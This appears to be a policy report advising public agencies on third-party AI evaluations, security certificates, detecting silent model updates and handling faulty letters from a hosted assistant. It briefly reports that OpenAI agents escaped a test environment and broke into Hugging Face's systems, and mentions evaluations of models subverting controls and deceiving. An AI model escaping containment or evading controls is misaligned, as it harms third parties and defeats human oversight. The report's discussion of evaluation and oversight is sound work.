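Developers can redact much of the evidence in an outside evaluation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

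Deep access allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that METR had this doubt.

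METR had less freedom in earlier reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They saw only the report's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They say that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback did not change their conclusions. An agency should check the terms of each review, because access can differ greatly even between two METR reports on the same company published 16 days apart.

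OpenAI announced its own programme with METR and three other organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will help monitor and debug training. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.

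| Evaluator | Access | What the developer can keep from publication | What an agency can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Tools and systems, much as employees have | Non-public information | Published assessments, with redactions described |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | Confidential information | Two planned reports |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internal workings | Confidential information | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
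| METR at OpenAI | Saved versions and records from one large training run | Confidential information | Findings that METR publishes |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models for six weeks, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | One planned report |

OpenAI can also ask for time to fix problems before an assessor's report is published, under principles described in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, but an agency may meanwhile be using the service without knowing about the flaw.

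Interviews with staff are more tightly controlled than documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo is allowed to say so. This could matter to a buyer, because an engineer's casual remark may be the only evidence that a written rule about access is widely ignored.

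OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee level" access, but many safety researchers consider the pilot far more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant its requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, has editorial control of its report, and will disclose what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

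The ban on publishing results about internal-only models has little effect on a purchasing agency, since it can't buy those models anyway. For a benefits office, the final version matters most. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) has different priorities. It argues that tests of the final version come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally.

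An agency can read what the evaluators publish, but these arrangements give it no right to see the rest. The unredacted Transluce report, for example, will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An agency with a large contract could ask the vendor for evidence relevant to its own service, under a confidentiality agreement. Such a request could be reasonable, since Anthropic's stated worry was rival developers.

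### Tests by government institutes

CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in the UK also test models before release. OpenAI described working with both, using their earlier names, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). It gave outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as final launch candidates. Early access helps an institute find problems while the developer can still fix them, but results from an early version may not describe the one on sale.

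According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the outside assessments of GPT-5 covered subjects such as long autonomous tasks, deception, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. A national security agency might want all of these, but a benefits office would learn something about misuse and nothing about how well the model reads bank statements.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside assessors' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". The developer therefore decides what most buyers learn. The US and UK AI safety institutes have sometimes published results themselves, including a joint November 2024 report on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

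A public agency can ask about unpublished findings. An American agency could go through GSA, which has an agreement with CAISI, and a British department could ask the institute directly, since both are in the same government. The institute may have promised the developer confidentiality, so the agency should ask questions with short answers, such as whether the institute tested the exact version on offer and whether it knows of a reason not to use it for casework.

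### The European Commission's powers

Developers can choose whether to let METR or Apollo evaluate their models, but they can't lawfully refuse the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and, if these aren't enough to determine whether a developer is complying, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate *systemic risks*, the large-scale dangers that the Act associates with the most capable models.

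To evaluate a model, the Commission can require access to it through its API or other suitable technical means, including source code. The Commission could therefore get much closer to white-box access than any customer can. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

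A purchasing agency can't order an evaluation. The Act lets a national *market surveillance authority*, the body that enforces its rules on AI products, ask the Commission to use these powers when necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work. An agency that suspects a breach can complain to its national authority and ask it to make the request. If the agency built its own application on the model, it may count as a downstream provider and could complain directly to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

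The complaint has to concern a breach of the Act. If a model becomes worse at explaining eligibility rules, that may breach the agency's contract but not the developer's duties under the Act. The Commission also has to protect trade secrets, so an agency whose complaint leads to an evaluation may see only a short public decision. An agency whose caseworkers are using a faulty service can't wait for that decision.

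Even a regulator can have trouble identifying the model it is investigating. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could produce sexualised images of minors, and the Commission opened proceedings under another law, the Digital Services Act. Ristea and Mavroudis note that it remains unclear which version produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem. A regulator with the power to inspect a model still needs the developer to have recorded which version it was running.

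American regulators have weaker powers. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, California's SB 53 did not require a report because it covers only incidents involving death, injury or a narrowly defined catastrophic risk. In the only outside investigation, three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information.

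### Relying on someone else's evaluation

If an integrator offers a benefits office Claude Fable 5 and supports its bid with METR's June 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, the office can check how much of that evaluation applies to Fable 5 before giving the bid any credit for it.

An office reading an evaluator's report should first check which version and configuration were tested. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights but not safeguards, so a finding about the most the model can do may apply to both, but a finding about refusals or harmful answers would not carry over. If the report doesn't name an exact version, the office should ask the evaluator for it, because without it the finding is what Ristea and Mavroudis call unbound.

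An evaluation's date matters because safeguards can change soon afterwards. METR published its summary on 9 June, and Anthropic announced its change to Fable 5's safeguards within two days. A new model also needs a new evaluation. In September, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 separately, using 212 benchmark scores and other information from Anthropic, along with ten business days of its own API tests. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

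The office should then compare the risks the evaluator tested with the risks of its own use. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. That matters for public safety, but it doesn't show whether the model would be right about self-employed tenants. After these checks, the METR summary gives the office almost no reason to prefer this bid, and the integrator's own test on benefits questions would be more useful.

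If an evaluation covers the right risks, the office can test whether its service behaves like the one the evaluator examined. It could ask the evaluator for 100 of the test cases, with the original answers and scores, and run the cases through the caseworkers' application. If the evaluator recorded 95 acceptable answers and the office gets 80, the evaluator's finding probably doesn't apply to the office's service. Similar scores would suggest, but not prove, that the configurations match.

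The contract should ensure that the agency learns when the evaluation goes out of date. It can name the evaluation, list the model version and safeguards it covered, and require the vendor to report any change to either within five working days. The vendor should also pass on any correction or withdrawal by the evaluator. Until someone repeats the evaluation, the agency should treat it as a record of what was tested and rely on its own acceptance test.

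An agency should also ask who paid the evaluator, what access it had and who could edit the report. Transluce plans to document these conditions for its evaluations using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. An agency could ask every bidder's evaluator to complete the same form.

### What security certificates cover

Vendors often answer questions about an AI model with a security certificate. These certificates can cover some things an agency can't see in the model's answers, such as who can change the service and how long it keeps data, but they don't certify how the model behaves.

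| Document | What the auditor examines | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Whether a company's controls worked over a stated period | Whether the report covers the AI service and the cloud host |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | How a company manages information security | The products and sites in its scope |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How a company manages its AI work, including risks and responsibilities | Whether its scope includes the model or only the application |
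| FedRAMP authorisation | The security of a cloud service for US federal data | Whether the authorised service includes the model |

A SOC 2 report is often the most useful document because it describes individual controls and lists the failures the auditor found. For example, an agency can check whether the report includes a rule that two people must approve each change to the live service, and whether the auditor found changes that only one person had approved. A Type 1 report describes the controls on a single date and doesn't show whether they worked over time.

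The report may not cover the company that runs the model. Under a common approach called the *carve-out method*, the auditor excludes the controls of the integrator's suppliers. The integrator could then have a clean report even if the cloud host kept every question for years, so the agency should also ask for the host's and developer's reports.

The optional SOC 2 category *processing integrity* concerns whether a system processes data completely and accurately for its stated purpose. It does not establish that a model's answers are correct, since a service can deliver every request to the model and every reply to the caseworker even when the replies misstate the law. Although its title mentions AI, ISO/IEC 42001 certifies how a company manages its AI work, not how well its models perform. A certified company may still release a worse model.

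An agency can check a certificate much as it checks an evaluation. It should confirm that the certificate names the right legal entity and product, check the dates, and ask the vendor to notify it if an auditor suspends the certificate or narrows its scope. A report for the year to 30 September does not directly cover a service that the vendor launched the following November.

### Whether agencies should share an evaluation service

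Few agencies can afford specialists who can read a SOC 2 report, test for substitution and question a developer's engineers. If a team of four cost $800,000 a year, one agency would probably refuse to pay for it alone, but 40 agencies could share it for $20,000 each. The team could run the drift and refusal tests, keep a record of each model version and warn all 40 agencies on the same day.

A shared service would also have more data. A test that compares 1,500 cases from each of two groups of claimants is too large for most offices, but 15 offices could supply 200 cases each.

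A team that represents 40 customers might also get better access. A developer has little reason to open its change logs to a town council, but it might open them to the team, especially if that saved it from 40 separate audits. The customers would have to authorize the team to read confidential findings and tell them only whether to continue using the service.

Sharing a team has drawbacks besides the fee. The team's results would apply to the configuration it tested, but each member might have a different integrator, prompt and region. A vendor could also learn to recognise one team's tests more easily than those of 40 separate offices. If the team missed a fault, every member might miss it, because each would assume that the experts had checked. And a team that depended on a developer's goodwill for access might hesitate to publish bad findings about that developer.

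Such a team would need more than access to do its work well. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter, according to EconoTimes. A new public body would have to compete for expert evaluators with the companies it was checking.

Agencies would probably do best to share the work that is the same for all of them and do the rest themselves. A central team can read certificates, watch for changes in a common model and negotiate with developers. Each benefits office should write its own questions about eligibility, because its staff know its rules better than any outside evaluator does.

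## Responding when a change is detected

A shared team could warn 40 agencies about a change on the same day, but each agency would still have to decide what to do about its own service. Suppose a benefits office uses a hosted assistant to draft 2,000 letters every day and sends them without a second reading. At acceptance, 3% of the letters had a serious fault, such as a wrong amount or a missing deadline. An unannounced update raises that to 5%, so the office now sends 100 faulty letters a day instead of 60.

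If the office finds the change after one day, the update will have caused 40 extra faulty letters. If it waits seven days for the vendor's notice, the total will be 280. Under GSA's clause, a contractor that took three weeks to identify the change could give notice on day 28, after 1,120 extra faulty letters, and still meet the deadline.

### Confirming the alarm

The office should first repeat the test with new requests. A daily test at the 1% significance level gives about 3.7 false alarms a year, while Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At those rates, only about one alarm in five would be real. If the repeat test detects 80% of real changes, about 95% of the alarms it confirms would be real.

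A change may have been real even if a repeat test finds nothing. The faulty code behind Grok's antisemitic posts was live for only 16 hours, so a test the next day could have missed it. The office should keep the readings and test again at the same time of day as the original alarm.

Next, the office should find out whether it or its integrator changed anything. Someone may have uploaded a new policy manual, edited the system prompt or updated the test software. The office can check by sending the host the stored requests from March, complete with the old prompt and retrieved passages. If the answers match the baseline, the cause is probably in the application. If they differ, it is more likely at the host or the developer. The office can make this comparison only if it also recorded a baseline directly from the host.

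*You've Changed* (2025), which presents a method for detecting model changes from generated text, recommends that developers look at the model first if an application starts misbehaving and the model has also changed. The two events may still be unrelated.

### Rerunning the acceptance cases

Once a second alarm confirms the first, the office should hold the letters that could do the most harm, such as those that stop a payment or demand money back. It can then rerun its acceptance cases. If 3% of cases get worse and 1% get better, the office needs about 780 cases for an 80% chance of detecting the decline. The March results are on file, so staff mark only the new answers. At three minutes each, that is 39 hours of work, which eight people could finish in a day.

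Suppose 23 cases got worse and eight got better. The McNemar statistic is 15² / 31, or 7.3, which is above the threshold of 3.84. The estimated decline is 1.9 percentage points, plus or minus 1.4, so the update is probably causing about 10 to 66 extra faulty letters a day.

Using fewer test cases saves a small office time but makes it more likely to miss faults. Alaska's court system wrote 91 questions to test AVA, its chatbot for people dealing with a dead relative's property, but found the test too time-consuming to run and mark, according to a news report copied by the AI Incident Database. The team cut the test to 16 questions, TechStory reported. Sixteen well-chosen questions can expose a gross failure, but if 5% of answers are faulty, a test of that size will show no faults 44% of the time.

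Markers should look at more than accuracy, since a letter can state every amount correctly and still omit the right to appeal. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six measures for the British government's chatbot, including whether answers stick to official content and whether they are complete. The chatbot's developers aimed for each iteration to improve at least one measure without making any other worse. An agency could hold a vendor's update to the same standard.

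### Saving evidence

The office should start saving evidence at the first alarm, because the vendor or integrator may delete logs on a schedule. It needs the test program, the vendor's change log, and the requests and answers from before and after the change, with their request identifiers and the other details it logged at acceptance. If it emails the vendor a hash of these files the same day, it can later show that nobody has altered them since.

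Records law may already require some of this. The US Federal Records Act forbids federal agencies to destroy records unless a schedule approved by the National Archives allows it. The letters are plainly records, but a host's routing logs may not be, so the agency should ask for those in writing. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require agencies that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, though a claimant's appeal can easily last longer.

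Ending a contract can destroy evidence. Zava notes that GSA's October clause requires permanent deletion of government data at closeout, including caches, copies and backups, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. An office that terminates over a faulty update should first direct in writing that the relevant data be kept. According to LexBlog, GSA's March draft required evidence to be preserved for 90 days after a security incident, but a drop in the quality of letters would probably not have counted as a security incident.

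### Asking the vendor what changed

In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers in their field study to confirm and describe earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it made changes regularly. Across the study, the team counted nine suspected changes at Fireworks, seven at Nebius, six at Lambda and one at xAI.

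A small agency should not expect a better answer than the researchers got unless its contract entitles it to one, even though a paying agency has more leverage than researchers and four providers are a small sample.

The contract could let the office submit request identifiers from before and after an alarm. The vendor would then have two working days to state which version of the weights, system prompt, filters and serving software handled each request. It could identify each version by a number or hash, which would show which components had changed without disclosing a trade secret. It would also have to give the time of the change, estimate the share of the office's requests affected and say whether it could restore the old configuration.

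An integrator can make this promise only if its host and the developer make the same promise to it. All three would have to keep their deployment records for an agreed period, because a vendor that has deleted its records can truthfully say it doesn't know. If the vendor misses the deadline, the contract could treat the change as confirmed and reduce that month's bill.

### When the two sides disagree

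Without the vendor's records, an agency can show that answers differ but not why. Journalists faced a simpler version of this problem with New York City's chatbot for businesses. THE CITY (2024) twice repeated a question about withholding rent that a tenant lawyer had already asked. Both answers differed drastically from the one the lawyer had received, and one included a disclaimer the reporters had not seen before. The reporters suggested that the chatbot might be undergoing changes. Random sampling could also explain the differences, and three answers are too few to determine the cause.

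An office with a proper baseline can rule out chance as a likely explanation. The vendor can still blame the policy manual, the integrator's prompt or a routine change of processors. The office does not have to prove the cause if the contract sets a maximum rate of faulty letters on an agreed test. A failed test would then reduce the bill unless the vendor showed that the office had caused the decline. An integrator doesn't fully control this risk, so it will probably agree to a limited credit more readily than to open-ended damages.

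The vendor may also ask to see the questions it failed, which is reasonable, but the office can't safely reuse them afterwards. According to Pullin and colleagues, GSA's June draft would have required the government to reveal its benchmarks only when it based an adverse action on them. An office could split its cases in half at random and disclose only one half, as long as that half was large enough to prove the decline alone. The two sides could also name a neutral tester in the contract to run the private questions and report only the scores.

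### Choosing what to do

| Choice | Result that would justify it | In the letter example |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | No significant decline, and enough cases to rule out one that matters | 20 of 780 cases get worse and 18 get better |
| Add human review | A significant decline, with faults that readers can spot | Reading every letter takes 100 hours a day |
| Fall back to another model | A significant decline, and a tested alternative that does better on the same cases | An alternative with 4% faulty letters sends 80 a day instead of 100 |
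| Suspend | A fault that could do serious harm, or an unknown error rate, with no adequate review or fallback | Staff write the urgent letters themselves |

To justify continuing, the office needs evidence that any decline is small, not just a test that finds no significant decline. In the table's example, the true decline is unlikely to exceed 1.8 percentage points. If the office had run only 200 cases, with five worse and five better, the true decline could be as large as three points.

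Human review of all 2,000 letters would need 13 or 14 full-time readers. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture considered such oversight unworkable after staff reductions. The benefits office may be able to review fewer letters. If the new faults are all in letters to self-employed claimants, and those make up a tenth of the total, reading them would take ten hours a day.

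Readers who checked every letter would have to catch 40 of the 100 daily faults to bring the error rate back to its old level. The office can measure what share they catch by adding letters with known faults. Readers will probably spot a missing deadline more often than a wrong amount, because they can check the amount only by opening the case file.

A fallback model must not depend on the part of the service that failed. If the fault is in the integrator's retrieval software, a second model that uses the same software will have the same problem. The fallback may also be older. The US State Department moved its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4.1 after President Trump's order of 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products. Staff who had built custom assistants on Claude had until 6 March to move them, Defense One (2026) reported. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads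 Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) cites an internal document that dates the chatbot's data to May 2024. A benefits office making a similar switch should test the fallback model on questions about rules and payment rates that have changed since it was trained.

An agency doesn't always need a statistical test before suspending use of a model. One letter that wrongly tells a claimant there is no right to appeal is reason enough to stop letters of that kind until someone has found the cause. New York City, by contrast, left its chatbot online after journalists showed that it was advising businesses to break the law, although Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that some answers were wrong, according to the Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024).

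If the vendor repairs the service or restores the old version, the office should rerun the cases before it lifts any restrictions.

### Letters and decisions already sent

The office also has to find the people who received faulty letters. It should check every letter sent between the last test that showed no change and the day of the repair. Over seven days, that is 14,000 letters, which would take 700 hours to read. The office can't tell in advance which of the 700 faulty letters resulted from the update, but every claimant with a wrong letter needs a correction anyway.

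If the office has kept the inputs, software can narrow the search by sending them to the fallback model and comparing the amounts, dates and outcomes in the two sets of letters. If 8% of the letters differ, staff have 1,120 to read, which takes 56 hours. This method misses any mistake that both models make, so staff should also read a random sample of the letters that match. They should start with letters about refused, reduced or reclaimed benefits.

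If the decision was right and the letter misstated it, a corrected letter may be enough. The office should consider giving the claimant a new appeal period where the law allows, since someone who received a wrong explanation may not have known there was anything to appeal. If a caseworker relied on a faulty answer to make the decision, the office has to review the decision itself.

Rules on reopening decisions vary by country and benefit. The US Social Security Administration can reopen a decision on retirement or disability insurance within 12 months for any reason, and within four years for good cause. In Germany, a social security authority must generally withdraw a decision that wrongly denied benefits, even after the appeal deadline has passed. Recovering an overpayment is often harder, because many systems protect claimants who relied on the decision in good faith.

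### Whether daily monitoring is worth the cost

With the software comparison, each day the change goes undetected adds eight hours of reading. Correcting the 40 extra faulty letters at half an hour each adds another 20 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, the total is $1,400 a day, not counting any harm to claimants.

Daily text comparisons would cost about $2,300 a year at Claude Fable 5.1's prices. False alarms add little, because each repeat test costs about $6 and an office would see a false alarm on both the daily test and its repeat only about once in 27 years, if the tests are independent. Each real but harmless change costs more, because it requires 39 hours of marking, or $1,950. With one such change a year, monitoring costs about $4,250 and pays for itself if it reduces the time harmful changes last by a total of about three days a year.

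Someone has to budget for repeated testing. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that ran a standard set of tests on five models four times a day. It ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Public cases

Well-documented cases of a public agency suspending a hosted model because its behaviour had changed are hard to find. The closest is GSA's treatment of Grok in 2025. GSA had prepared an agreement with xAI but removed Grok from the contracts, according to heise online's *Grok's anti-Semitic tirades cost xAI government contract*. FedScoop notes that Wired's original report cited only two sources for the reason, who believed it was Grok's hateful remarks. GSA was also dropping a planned purchase, not suspending a service already in use.

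Other officials decided differently about the same company. Fortune (2025) reported that the Defense Department signed a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million about a week after the update that caused the remarks. On 25 September, GSA announced an agreement that let agencies buy Grok for $0.42 per organisation (Bloomberg Government, *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies*, 2025). An agency considering that offer had good reason to ask what tests GSA had run since July.

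Britain's GOV.UK Chat is an example of a planned replacement. It moved from the technology behind ChatGPT to Claude, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots over 18 months, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. The team measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and users' trust. An office responding to an alarm has only days to choose a replacement, so it needs to prepare its questions and measures beforehand.
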